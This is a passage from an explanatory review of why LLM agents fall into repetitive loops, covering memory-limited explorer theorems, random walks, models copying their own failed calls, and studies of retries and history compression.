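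| The model learns about the past only from the last $W$ steps | Notes, summaries, a step counter | It can keep changing after the window has filled |
| Every failed step leaves the same record | A clock on the page, newly worded reasoning, misread images | It varies from step to step |
| The environment responds in the same way each time | A slow server, a moving opponent | It can rise without any change in the agent's behaviour |
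| The sampling rule stays the same | A harness that raises the temperature after repeated failures | It can jump to a new value |

Random sampling occasionally produces an unlikely action, which is why $q$ can lie between 0 and 1. It also means that a model which writes out its reasoning will rarely use exactly the same words twice, so the window doesn't repeat exactly and $q$ varies a little. If the new sentences all express the same plan, as Model E's often did, a constant $q$ is still a good approximation. But a chance remark such as "perhaps there is something further down the page" stays in the window for the next $W$ steps and could raise the chance of escape during that time.

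An agent that keeps repeating the same action can still escape the loop if its environment changes. If the library's server was just slow, the fiftieth click may work. Changes on the screen, even ones unrelated to the task, can also alter what the model does.

Zenkri and Brock gave GPT-4o up to 20 steps to solve a simulated lockbox and, with a set probability, told it the opposite of what its last action had done. With accurate reports, it solved the puzzle in 23.3% of trials. When 40% of the reports were false, it did so about 2.85 times as often. Loops, which they defined as sequences of at least three actions that recur within a trial, fell by about 26% from roughly 80% of trials. When the share of false reports rose further, the success rate declined again.

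The false reports may have helped by giving the model new input, which would fit the argument, but the evidence is indirect. There were only 30 trials at each noise level, and the link between fewer loops and more successes is a correlation. A false report can also lead the model to treat a stuck part as having moved, and the model may then try another part for the wrong reason.

A step counter is a much simpler way to make repeated inputs differ. If the harness adds a line such as "step 3,000 of 5,000" to every input, the agent can tell a long wait from a short one even with $W = 1$. With the counter, $q$ can rise over time, but a model that ignores the number will behave as before.

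Notes can do more, since they can record what the agent has tried as well as for how long. "Continue has failed 40 times; check the rest of the form" would give the library agent a good reason to scroll down. But a note can also preserve a mistake. *on getting unstuck* describes how Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote down a false belief while playing Pokémon Red and then acted as though it were true. If the library agent notes that the website is down, that note can stay in its input and keep $q$ low long after the rest of the loop has left the window.

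## What has been proved about explorers with limited memory?

Long before language models existed, mathematicians studied explorers that forget where they have been. These explorers are much simpler than a language-model agent, but the theorems about them separate two causes of staying stuck that the constant-chance argument combines: too little memory and too little randomness in the agent's choices.

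### A deterministic agent ends up in a cycle

Suppose an agent's memory can have $M$ different contents, its environment can be in $N$ different states, and nothing happens by chance, so the current memory and state together determine what comes next. There are only $MN$ combinations of memory and state, so by the pigeonhole principle one of them must repeat after at most $MN$ steps. The same steps then follow as before, so the agent repeats the same cycle forever.

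For example, suppose the library's website has 8 states and the agent remembers only its last two actions, each chosen from four. There are then 16 possible memories and 128 combinations of state and memory, so the agent must repeat a combination within 128 further steps. After that, it will never reach a new page.

This theorem does not apply to an agent with a complete record of its run, because its memory is never the same twice. The agent could use the record to search the site systematically, but it might not.

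### Language models as Markov chains

With random sampling, the current combination determines only the probabilities of what comes next, so the process is a Markov chain. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to a model that only generates text. Each state is a possible content of the context window. The model adds one token at a time, and once the window is full, the oldest token drops out.

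With two possible tokens and a window of three, there are $2 + 4 + 8 = 14$ states. The window soon fills, and from then on the chain moves only among the eight states with a full window. The formula for temperature given earlier never makes a probability exactly zero, so the model can write any token at any point. With a window of $K$ tokens, it can therefore turn any full window into any other in $K$ steps, which means it can't stay forever in a window full of repeated text. Zekri and colleagues deduce that the chain has a single long-run distribution, whatever the prompt was.

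They also limit how long this takes. After $n$ steps, the chance of being in any given state differs from its long-run value by at most

$$(1-2\varepsilon)^{\lfloor n/K \rfloor - 1},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the smallest chance of getting from one full window to another in $K$ steps. In a tiny model with the 14 states above, the chain settled after about 300 steps at a temperature of 1 and after about 30 at a temperature of 2. At 0.2 it still hadn't settled after a million.

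A real model can escape in theory, but the theorem gives no useful limit on how long that will take. A full window can lead to any of the others, so $\varepsilon$ is at most one divided by the number of full windows. For GPT-3, an early large model, $\varepsilon$ is therefore smaller than $10^{-9000}$.

This chain leaves out the agent's environment. The full chain has to track the state of the website as well as the window, and the website can contain traps that no text can undo, such as a deleted file. But suppose that, from every situation the agent can get into, some sequence of at most $d$ actions leads out, and that the agent takes each of those actions with probability at least $p$. Then it has a chance of at least $p^d$ of getting out in any $d$ steps, so it will eventually escape, after at most $d/p^d$ steps on average. The *maze traversal puzzle* page in the University of Alberta's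 course notes starts from the same idea to show that a random walk can reach every reachable cell of a maze.

With $p = 0.1$, an agent reaches an exit one action away in at most 10 steps on average. For an exit four actions away, the upper bound on the average is 40,000 steps. Greedy decoding removes these guarantees, and samplers that discard unlikely tokens before drawing can remove them too.

### Two cells that look the same

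An agent starts in the left or right cell of a three-cell corridor with the exit in the middle. The two starting cells look identical, and walking into the end wall has no effect. To reach the exit, the agent must go right from the left cell and left from the right cell.

| Rule | Steps from the left cell | Steps from the right cell |
|---|---|---|
| Always go right | 1 | Never gets out |
| Toss a fair coin | 2 on average | 2 on average |
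| Go right with probability 90% | 1.1 on average | 10 on average |
| Go right, then left if that failed | 1 | 2 |

Each fixed rule, "always right" or "always left", fails from one of the cells. Choosing by coin flip gets the agent out of either cell, and remembering one action works better still. A trained model without that memory is most like the 90% rule. It prefers one direction, and if that direction is wrong, it takes a long time to choose the other. The library agent has the same problem when a slow server and an unticked box produce the same screenshot.

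*Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) proves that the gap between these rules can be as large as you like. In its example, two states look the same to the agent. Action A earns a reward of $R$ in the first state and moves the agent to the second, where action B earns $R$ and moves it back. The wrong action in either state gives a reward of $-R$ and leaves the agent where it is.

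An agent that always picks A earns $R$ at most once and then loses $R$ at every step. An agent that picks between A and B by tossing a fair coin earns zero on average. An agent that alternates between A and B loses $R$ at most once and then earns $R$ at every step, but it has to remember its last action. If $R = 1$ and each later reward counts for 90% of the one before it, always picking the same action scores at most $-8$ in total, tossing a coin scores 0 on average, and alternating scores at least 8. An agent that could tell the states apart would score 10. The gaps between these scores grow in proportion to $R$.

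A memoryless policy is a rule that chooses actions using only the current observation. According to *Learning Policies with External Memory*, Littman proved in 1994 that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, so no method can do it efficiently in every case unless P = NP. The same paper adds that memoryless policies often do fairly well in practice; in many tasks, no two important states look alike.

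An agent that chooses its direction by tossing a coin needs many steps in a longer corridor. If there are 100 identical cells on each side of the exit and the agent starts at one end, tossing a fair coin at each step takes it to the exit in $100 \times 101 = 10{,}100$ steps on average. An agent that can count can go right 100 times and then left 100 times, which brings it to the exit within 200 steps from any cell. Counting to 200 takes eight bits of memory.

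### Mazes that defeat any fixed memory

The agent could need more than eight bits of memory in a larger environment, and no fixed amount is enough for every environment. Budach proved in 1978 that no finite automaton, a deterministic machine with a fixed number of internal states, can explore every maze. The mazes are finite pieces of a square grid, and the machine can tell north from south.

*Graph Exploration By A Finite Automaton* (Fraigniaud, Ilcinkas and colleagues, 2004) shows that for every robot with $K$ states, there is a graph (a network of nodes joined by edges) with at most $K+1$ nodes that the robot can't fully explore. The nodes in these graphs have no labels, but the edges at each node are numbered.

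The proof starts from a pigeonhole argument. The robot walks through an infinite tree where every node has three edges, numbered 1, 2 and 3, and each edge has the same number at both ends. Every node looks the same, so the robot's next state depends only on its current one. Since the robot has only $K$ states, it repeats one after at most $K$ steps, and from then on its moves repeat too.

In one example from Fraigniaud and colleagues, the robot crosses edges numbered 1, 3, 3, 2 and then repeats 2, 3, 2, 3, 3, 2, 1, 2 forever. Crossing the same edge number twice in a row returns the robot to where it was, so many of these moves cancel. Each round of eight moves takes it only two nodes further along a path whose edges are numbered 3, 1, 3, 1 and so on. Fraigniaud and colleagues then bend that path into a ring. Every node the robot visits looks the same as before, so it keeps circling the ring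 and never explores part of the graph.

Each robot has some graph designed to trap it, but another robot may explore that graph easily. In *Impact of memory size on graph exploration capability*, Fraigniaud, Ilcinkas and Pelc (2007) proved that robots can explore strictly more graphs if their number of states grows enough (polynomially), but left open whether every smaller increase also helps.

A robot can explore a graph of known size with little memory. The 2004 work also describes a robot that keeps a list of the edges on its path from the start, so that it can go back and try the others. If no two nodes are more than $D$ edges apart and none has more than $d$ edges, the robot needs memory proportional to $D \log d$, and in the worst case no robot can use substantially less. In a building where each room has at most four doors and no two rooms are more than ten doors apart, the list takes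 about 20 bits.

A single screenshot takes up far more than the 20 bits the agent needs. Yet a window of the last five steps can still lack those 20 bits because it keeps the latest steps instead of the route, so on this evidence the content of an agent's memory matters more than its size.

The agent can also store the information outside itself. In the two-dimensional mazes, a robot with a fixed memory succeeds if it can drop and pick up two pebbles, but one pebble isn't enough. For general graphs, *Tight bounds for undirected graph exploration with pebbles and multiple agents* (Disser, Hackfeld and Klimm, 2018) proves that the number of pebbles must grow in proportion to $\log \log n$, where $n$ is the number of nodes. This growth is very slow. In base 2, $\log \log n$ is about 3.3 for a thousand nodes and 4.9 for a billion.

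Some explorers have no internal memory and can only recolour the node they are on. Six colours are enough for them to explore any connected graph. *Color Complexity of Recolorable Graph Exploration* (Hiraoka, Imori and colleagues, 2026) proves with the help of a computer that three are too few. A browser that shows visited links in purple gives a web agent a similar mark, provided the agent takes notice of it.

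### Random walks get everywhere

A robot that picks an edge at random at every node needs no memory, and Budach's theorem doesn't apply to it. Aleliunas, Karp and colleagues (1979) proved in *Random Walks, Universal Traversal Sequences, and the Complexity of Maze Problems* that such a robot visits every node of any connected graph in an average time that grows only polynomially with the number of nodes.

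The argument is short. Let the graph have $n$ nodes and $m$ edges. In the long run, the walk crosses every edge equally often in both directions, so it crosses a given edge in a given direction once every $2m$ steps on average. After crossing from $u$ to $v$, the robot therefore takes $2m$ steps on average to make that same crossing again, and in between it must have returned to $u$. So a round trip between two neighbours takes at most $2m$ steps on average. It takes $n-1$ edges to connect all the nodes, and a robot that makes a round trip along each of them has been everywhere. The average time to visit every node is thus at most

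$$2m(n-1).$$

A ten-by-ten grid has 100 nodes and 180 edges, which gives at most 35,640 steps. The robot needs memory only to know when to stop. If it knows $n$, it can count its steps using a number of bits proportional to $\log n$.

An explorer with that much memory doesn't need randomness. Disser and colleagues describe a deterministic method, due to Reingold, that explores any graph of known size in polynomial time with memory proportional to $\log n$. In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of a much more general result, L = RL = BPL. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) explains that this means "probabilistic logspace and deterministic logspace are the same thing". If a program can reliably solve a yes-or-no problem in polynomial time with coin tosses and logarithmic memory, then a program without coin tosses can also solve it with logarithmic memory. The previous best general method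 needed memory growing like $\log^{3/2} n/\sqrt{\log \log n}$, according to *What the Machine Invented* (2026). However, these programs can reread their input at any time, while an agent in an unknown maze has to walk back to look again.

The polynomial limit on random walks depends on every move being reversible. Disser and colleagues warn that a random walk can take exponentially long when some moves go only one way. Websites and games have many such moves. Suppose a form has 20 pages, each with two buttons, and the wrong button sends the agent back to page 1. An agent that chooses at random needs $2^{21}-2$ clicks on average (about 2.1 million). An agent that remembers which button failed on each page needs at most 230 clicks and about 20 bits of memory.

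### Is the problem memory or randomness?

An agent stays stuck forever in an environment that has a way out only if it has too little useful memory to search systematically and never makes the unlikely choice that would free it. Adding randomness prevents a permanent loop as long as every necessary action has some chance of being chosen. Adding memory makes the search faster, and enormously so in cases like the 20-page form.

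Whether a lack of randomness or a lack of memory matters more depends on how many steps the agent must get right to escape the loop. If the library agent only has to scroll down once, a modest chance of scrolling is enough, even without memory. If it has to find a help page, follow the right link and fill in three fields in order, a little extra randomness will hardly ever produce the whole sequence, so the agent needs a record of what it has already tried.

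"Too little randomness" also covers agents that sample at random but put nearly all the probability on one bad action. If the chance of scrolling is tiny, the agent will usually run out of budget before it scrolls. More randomness would help here, and so would a better estimate of which action is likely to work, but none of these theorems deals with such estimates.

### Why trained models don't follow the worst case

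All the impossibility results allow an opponent to design the maze after studying the explorer. A library website, by contrast, is designed for people with imperfect memories to use, and its pages have titles and labelled buttons. A model trained on many such sites can also predict that a form that won't submit probably has an empty field, whereas the robots in the theorems have no general information about mazes.

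The size bound in Fraigniaud and colleagues' theorem is also too large to show whether a model will get stuck on a website with 50 pages. A greedy model with GPT-3's window has more than $10^{9000}$ possible memories, and the theorem guarantees only that some graph with at most that many nodes will trap it.

Trained models can also do much worse than the theorems require. In the room where GPT-3.5-turbo was looking for soap, a simple program could search the cabinets in order, storing only the number of the last one it had opened. The model's context probably contained that number several times, but the model still went back to cabinet 1.

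## Does seeing its own repeats help a model stop, or make it copy them?

A longer memory should help a stuck agent by letting the model see what has failed, but it may also lead the model to repeat the failed action. Language models learn by predicting how a text continues, and text that has repeated several times often keeps repeating. Five failed clicks on Continue are evidence that clicking doesn't work, but they also form a pattern that the model may continue with a sixth.

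### Repetition in plain text

Researchers first measured this pull in models that only wrote text. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained a 750-million-parameter model on Wikipedia articles. Under greedy decoding, the model began an article about a lunar crater, wrote a sentence about its location, and then repeated that sentence over and over. In the human-written articles, immediate repeats of a sentence make up only about 0.02%.

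Xu and colleagues pasted up to 100 copies of a sentence into a model's input and recorded the probability the model gave each token of the next copy. They did this with 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books, and 1,000 strings of random words. After a single copy, more than 90% of the tokens were more likely than they had been the first time. The probability kept rising with further copies until it levelled off, an effect Xu and colleagues call self-reinforcement. It happened even with the random strings, but the probability rose faster and higher for sentences that were likely from the start, which are the kind greedy decoding favours.

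Circuits called induction heads are probably part of the explanation. They find an earlier place in the text where the last few tokens also appeared, and raise the probability of whatever came next there. If the library agent's transcript contains "click Continue" and the model has just written "click", an induction head makes "Continue" more likely. This is often useful, for example when a name has to stay the same throughout a document. Models also contain components that suppress copying, as Gumaan notes, so we can't predict what an agent will do from induction heads alone.

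### A failed call in the transcript

Unlike a page of repeated sentences, an agent's record shows that the action failed. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan tested whether this information outweighs a model's tendency to copy. The six models were very small by current standards, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and the whole study ran on a laptop processor.

Let $C$ be the context before a call, $a$ the call that will fail, and $o$ the error message. The corrective gain is

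$$G = \log \pi(a \mid C) - \log \pi(a \mid C, a, o),$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model writes exactly that call. A positive gain means that recording the failure made the model less likely to repeat the call, which is what the harness is for. If the probability instead rises from 2% to 10%, the gain is $\ln 0.02 - \ln 0.10 = -1.6$. The unit is the nat, and each nat is a factor of about 2.7.

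The main test used a simulated office with twelve tools for files, contacts, calendars and similar work. Gumaan broke correct calls in typical ways, such as leaving out a required argument or misspelling the tool's name, so that every model faced the same failures. The gain was negative for all six models, and in at least 90% of individual cases. It averaged −17.38 nats per call, or −1.03 per token, which multiplies each token's odds by 2.8.

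Two other measurements are easier to interpret. The first compares the probability of the failed call with those of the correct call and two other wrong calls. On average, the failed call's share of the four calls' total probability rose from 0.06 before the failure to 0.54 after it. The second is whether greedy decoding would write the failed call token for token, which it never did before the failure.

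| Model | Failed call's share before | Share after | Greedy decoding repeats the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.14 | 0.88 | 43% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 0.12 | 0.75 | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.01 | 0.60 | 3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.05 | 0.48 | 27% |

The average greedy repeat rate is 19%, but nearly all of it comes from the SmolLM2 family. Qwen2.5-0.5B gave the failed call 60% of the probability among the four candidates, yet it would have repeated the call only 3% of the time, because a model can also write something other than those four.

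### Copying and meaning

Gumaan then separated the effect of having the call in the transcript from the effect of learning that it failed. This took a third kind of record, in which the same call gets a neutral reply, $o_0$, such as "Call recorded." The effect splits into two terms:

$$-G = \underbrace{\log \frac{\pi(a \mid C, a, o_0)}{\pi(a \mid C)}}_{\text{copying}} + \underbrace{\log \frac{\pi(a \mid C, a, o)}{\pi(a \mid C, a, o_0)}}_{\text{meaning}}$$

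In the office test, the copying term averaged 14.5 nats and the meaning term 2.8, so 83% of the effect came from the wording of the call. If the models had made good use of the error message, the meaning term would have been strongly negative and cancelled the copying term. The error message, if anything, made a repeat slightly more likely, perhaps because it named the tool and the argument again.

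In a second test, on repairing short Python programs, the error message did make the models less likely to repeat the faulty program, but only slightly. For SmolLM2-360M, having the faulty program in the transcript raised that program's log-probability by 71 nats, and the error message lowered it by 0.7. The models apparently used some of the information in the message, but the tendency to copy was much stronger.

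Cutting the error message to a bare category made no clear difference, nor did adding a hint that named the right argument. Quoting the failed call inside the message, as many programs do, made a repeat 0.7 nats more likely. A second identical failure added 3.3 nats to the effect of the first. A third added much less, bringing the total addition to 4.0 nats, which fits the ceiling that Xu and colleagues found.

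Copying raises the log-probability of every call that resembles the failed one, including the correct call, which gained 4.3 nats on average. But the failed call gained about 13 nats more than the correct one, so copying still favoured the mistake.

### Changing how the harness records a failure

If the wording of the failed call causes most of the effect, the harness can leave that wording out. Gumaan replaced the failed call with a short description that the harness generated from its error information, for example that attempt 1 at creating an event had failed because of a badly formatted argument. This removed 76% of the effect. A note saying only that attempt 1 had failed worked at least as well, so the benefit came from removing the call, not from explaining the error. Instructing the model not to repeat failed calls barely changed the probability of a repeat.

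Gumaan also let one of the models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, work freely on 24 tasks, with greedy decoding and at most six steps per task. Gumaan added one more remedy to the comparison, a block that stops the model from completing any call that has already failed.

| What the harness does after a failure | Tasks solved | Failed calls that repeat an earlier failure | Runs ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
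| Keeps the call and the error | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Keeps both and adds "do not repeat" | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Replaces the call with a description | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Keeps both and blocks the failed call | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Uses the description and the block | 33% | 7% | 4% |
| Deletes the attempt | 33% | 80% | 67% |

With so few tasks, the declines in repetition from the instruction and from the description alone could be due to chance. But the instruction raised the number of solved tasks from 10 to 14. Gumaan reports this gain but doesn't try to explain it. The instruction may be worth including even though its effect on repetition is unproven.

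The remedies that reduced repetition did not help the model solve more tasks. In one run with the block, the model kept its wrong call and added pieces of the error message as a new argument, so each call differed from the last but still contained the original mistake. Many failures also had nothing to do with loops, since 18% of the model's actions were ordinary prose where the harness required a call.

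In the last row, the agent repeated itself most when the harness deleted the record of the failure, whereas in the earlier test, recording a failure made a repeat more likely. The results differ because the failures came from different sources. In the earlier test, Gumaan planted calls that the models would hardly ever have written, so their probability had plenty of room to rise and almost none to fall. In the free runs, the failed call was the model's own first choice, so without a record of the failure, greedy decoding produced it again. A run with one good call and then five identical failures has four repeats among its five failures, so 80% is close to the maximum.

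For an agent's own mistakes, the ordinary record was much better than no record. Chen and colleagues likewise found that the larger Qwen3-8B repeated completed calls far less often when it could see them. But Gumaan's experiments also show that a record can do some harm, because it gives the model the exact text of the mistake.

### Retrying with the failed attempt in view

The same worry applies to agents that fail a whole task and try it again. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, models an agent whose context still holds the failed attempt. Each attempt takes $T$ tool calls, all of which must succeed. The chance of an error is $\varepsilon_0$ per call in the first attempt and a higher $\varepsilon_1$ in all later ones, so the attempts succeed with probabilities $p_0 = (1-\varepsilon_0)^T$ and $p_1 = (1-\varepsilon_1)^T$. Then

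$$P(\text{success within } K \text{ attempts}) = 1 - (1-p_0)(1-p_1)^{K-1}.$$

After the first failure, every retry has the same chance, just as every step does in a saturated window.

Yang applied this to Verdent, a coding agent, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Verdent solved 76.1% of them at the first attempt and 81.2% within three attempts. If every attempt had an independent 76.1% chance of success, three attempts would have solved 98.6%. Yang attributes the 17.4-point gap to the failed attempts in the context. Assuming eight calls per attempt, the error rate per call would have to rise about sevenfold, from 3.4% to 23.9%, to produce that gap.

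This is weak evidence for contamination. Yang calculated the higher error rate from the same 81.2% that the model reproduces, so the close fit was guaranteed. The problems also differ in difficulty. Suppose that the agent can't solve 18.8% of them and has a 93.7% chance of solving each of the others on every attempt, regardless of earlier failures. It would then solve 76.1% at the first attempt and 81.2% within three, without any contamination.

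Yang's two comparison cases, USEagent and OpenHands, started each retry from scratch, so they had no failed attempt in view. Over five attempts, they still fell 37 and 35 points short of the prediction for independent attempts, which Yang attributes to differences in difficulty. If such differences can produce gaps that large, they could also explain Verdent's.

Yang concludes that clearing the context before a retry always helps. This follows from the assumption in Yang's model that a fresh attempt is a new random draw with the original chance of success. The assumption did not hold for Gumaan's greedy agent, whose fresh attempts were copies of the old ones.

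### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, changed the errors in the history directly, which avoids the problem of difficulty. The model gets a list of 100 words, each with a number between −99 and 99. Each turn names one of the words, and the model adds that word's number to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and checked its accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model had added the new number properly to the previous total, so an earlier mistake didn't automatically make later answers wrong.

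Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. The largest models, with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect after a history without mistakes, so greater size had largely solved the problem of long contexts. But their accuracy still fell when the history contained mistakes.

Versions of Qwen3 that think before they answer did equally well at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the task right instead of producing the most likely continuation of the text. Another possible reason they give is that the harness removed the reasoning from earlier turns, and the new reasoning didn't refer back to the old answers.

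A shorter memory also helped. Gemma3 12B, which doesn't reason in this way, stayed accurate for longer when a sliding window hid most of its earlier answers. The window works for bookkeeping because the model needs only the latest total. With the same window, the library agent would lose the instruction about the declaration.

The errors in this task are wrong sums, not repeated actions, so it's uncertain whether the result applies to looping agents. Sinha and colleagues looked for a similar effect in agents by reading notes on failed runs from three benchmarks. They judged that something similar had happened in about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld. But their search also included overlong plans and misjudged progress, so these figures don't show how often an agent copied itself.

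*Contextual Drag* (2026) reports a less encouraging result for reasoning models. When their context contained a wrong solution, they tended to make errors with a similar structure, even with an explicit signal that the solution was wrong. Extra training and cleaning up the context helped only partly. One possible reason for the different result is that a model can ignore old totals when it adds a number, but is more likely to build on a draft solution.

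### Loops inside the reasoning

Reasoning models can also get stuck before they take any action. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave open models problems from a school mathematics contest. They counted an answer as looping if the same run of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. Under greedy decoding, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of its answers, and a 32-billion-parameter version looped in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30%, while QwQ-32B, whose answers it had learned from, looped in only 4%. Most models looped more on harder problems, and raising the temperature made loops rarer.

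Such a loop can start without any copying. Suppose the training text moves forward 70% of the time and goes back to the beginning 30% of the time. If the model has no information about which of five ways forward is right, it gives each a 14% probability. Going back, at 30%, is then the most likely single step, so greedy decoding chooses it every time. The library agent could loop in the same way if it had evidence that something on the form was missing but no evidence of which of five fields to check.

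Once a loop has begun, repetition can strengthen it. Pipis and colleagues saw models grow more confident with each repeat, and reproduced the effect in small models they trained to navigate a graph. In one version, 0.1% of the training examples only went back and forth between two nodes. As the trained model's own loop continued, its probability of going back rose towards 1. Without those examples, the probability stayed roughly constant.

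Training can also teach a model to use its record to avoid repeats. In another version of the task, the model had to try five branches until it found the goal. When trained on walks that chose at random among all five, it entered its most-visited branch almost 12 times on average and reached the goal in 44% of tests. Pipis and colleagues then lowered the probability of re-entering a branch in the training walks by 0.1. Under greedy decoding, a model trained on these walks never entered a branch twice and always reached the goal.

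In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) measured uncertainty and attention in two larger models as they fell into loops. At the start of a loop, the model's uncertainty about the next token dropped almost to zero. In the 14-billion-parameter model they examined most closely, attention went mainly to the beginning of the text and the latest 128 tokens. Once repeated text filled those 128 tokens, it drew even more attention and made another repeat more likely. A model can therefore behave as though repeats filled its whole context, even when the context contains plenty of other material. Before the exact repeats began, the models were already restating the same thought in new words.

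### Do larger and reasoning models escape?

The effect weakened from 23.9 nats at 135 million parameters to 13.9 at 1.7 billion within the one family that Gumaan tested at several sizes. The larger models copied less, but they didn't use the error message any better. Based on a line through all six models, the effect would reach zero at about 38 billion parameters. Leaving out one model moves that estimate to anywhere between 20 and 79 billion, and Gumaan advises against trusting it.

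*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) directly compares larger models on a task where they chose repeatedly among ten actions with different average rewards. Gemma2 2B became more certain of an action the more often that action appeared in its context, even if its average reward was low. Gemma2 27B became less certain as the repeats accumulated, but it kept choosing the best action it had tried so far and left others untested. A stuck agent with this habit would switch from a button that does nothing to any action that had worked better, but it might never try the one action that would get it unstuck.

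The studies of reasoning text disagree about whether larger models loop less. Pipis and colleagues found that they do, while Duan and colleagues found no significant relationship between size and looping on their 700 problems, which they had designed to provoke loops. The type of loop may explain the difference. In the Qwen3 results, loops of repeated sentences fell from 10.4% to 4.3% of answers between 8 and 32 billion parameters, but loops of repeated digits rose from 18.9% to 26.4%. Many of Duan and colleagues' problems ask for long calculations, such as square roots to hundreds of digits, which contest mathematics rarely needs.

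Training a model to reason can cause it to loop. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on another model's reasoning repeated sentences in 37% of its answers on these problems, while an ordinary instruction-tuned model of the same size never did. With thinking switched on, the strongest commercial models in the comparison looped in 4.7% (Claude Opus 4.1) and 5.3% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) of answers, nearly always on digits. Neither looped on two standard benchmarks.

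Both models date from 2025 and have since had several successors. None of these studies measures whether a leading model of late 2026 becomes more or less likely to repeat a call after reading that the call failed. Gumaan's test would need only a few hundred passes through each model, so anyone with access to a large model's token probabilities could find out with little compute.

### What copying does to q

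In a saturated window, the chance of escape $q$ is constant, but its value depends on how the recorded failures affect the model as the window fills. Suppose the odds that the library agent clicks Continue are 9 to 1 with no failures in view, and each failed click in the window multiplies those odds by a fixed factor.

| Effect of each failure on the odds of another click | $q$ with no failures in view | $q$ with $W = 5$, all failures | $q$ with $W = 10$, all failures |
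|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplies them by 1.5 (copying) | 10% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| None | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Divides them by 1.5 (learning) | 10% | 46% | 87% |

A longer window helps an agent that learns from its failures but hurts one that copies them. For the copying agent, doubling the window from five steps to ten raises the average wait to get out, once the window is full, from 69 steps to 520. With a complete history, its odds of clicking would grow without limit, and $q$ would shrink so fast that the agent would have about a 72% chance of never getting out. This probably doesn't happen in real models, because self-reinforcement levels off, so $q$ would settle at a low value instead of falling to zero.

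The effect can also change direction during a single loop. Gumaan's free-running agent repeated itself less when it could see its failure than when the harness had deleted that failure, but in the planted tests a second and third identical failure made another repeat more likely. If both effects occur in the same agent, $q$ rises after the first recorded failure and falls again as copies of that failure fill the window. The best chance of escape would then come early, before the copies make up most of the record.

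## Do agents loop more when their history is shortened?

Shortening the agent's history had opposite effects in two studies of the same model, Qwen3-8B. In one, the agent looped about twice as often once its history was compressed. In the other, it did much better on a range of tasks when it could see only its last six steps.

### More loops with less history

Chen and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on 300 tasks from CodeGym, which turns programming problems into tasks that an agent solves through tool calls. The agent had at most 30 turns per task.

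| History available to the agent | Runs with a loop | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 29.0% | 31.7% |
| Summarised at 4,096 tokens | 57.3% | 25.1% |
| Summarised at 2,048 tokens | 64.7% | 20.0% |
| Cut at 4,096 tokens, no summary | 65.3% | 18.0% |

A run counts as looping here after a single repeat, but the number of wasted steps rose too. With summaries at 4,096 tokens, exact repeats rose from 6.6% to 24.8% of all actions. Looser kinds of repetition hardly grew, and calls that nearly matched an earlier one became less common. One would expect this pattern from an agent that has lost the record of a call.

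The record-deletion test described earlier also supports this, but a missing record can't explain all the loops. In 25.2% of the compressed runs, the agent repeated a call that its context still contained verbatim, which is close to the 29.0% of runs that looped with a complete history. In another 32.1%, the agent repeated only calls that the harness had already summarised. Compression therefore seems to have left the agent's ordinary looping roughly unchanged and added loops caused by forgetting.

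A record also seems to have less effect as it gets older. Chen and colleagues took 150 points where the agent had looped, rebuilt its context in several ways, and sampled the next action at a temperature of 0.7.

| What the context contained | Agent made the call |
|---|---|
| History from before the call was first made | 73.7% |
| The same, plus a note that the call had been proposed | 73.9% |
| The same, plus a note of what the call would return | 29.0% |
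| History ending just after the call | 4.9% |
| Full history up to the loop | 16.5% |
| The same, with the record of the call deleted | 53.3% |

Much of the effect came from knowing the result, and a note about the plan alone made no difference. The rise from 4.9% to 16.5% suggests that the record became less useful as more history accumulated after it. However, the researchers picked these points because the agent looped there, which exaggerates the rise.

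### Other models and the cost of looping

Chen and colleagues also tested three Gemini models, with summaries at 1,400 tokens because their runs were shorter.

| Model | All tasks, complete history | All tasks, summarised | Long tasks, complete history | Long tasks, summarised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 34.0% | 36.0% | 40.8% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 40.0% | 52.7% | 46.5% | 65.5% |
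| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3% | 34.3% | 33.1% | 61.9% |

On long tasks, meaning those on which the harness compressed something, Gemini 3.1 Pro looped 1.9 times as often with compressed history as with complete history. Over all 300 tasks, the ratio was 1.6. The main text reports a ratio of 2.9, but that figure compares long compressed runs with complete-history runs of every length. The 1.9 ratio may also be too high, because a loop makes a run longer and so more likely to be compressed. The long tasks therefore include some on which the compressed agent happened to loop.

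The larger Qwen3 models also looped more after compression, going from 33.3% to 42.9% at 14 billion parameters and from 26.0% to 38.5% at 32 billion. Llama-3.1-8B looped about as often either way, in 44.0% of runs with a complete history and 43.7% with summaries, and its success rate hardly changed. Perhaps it had made so little use of its older history that losing it did no harm.

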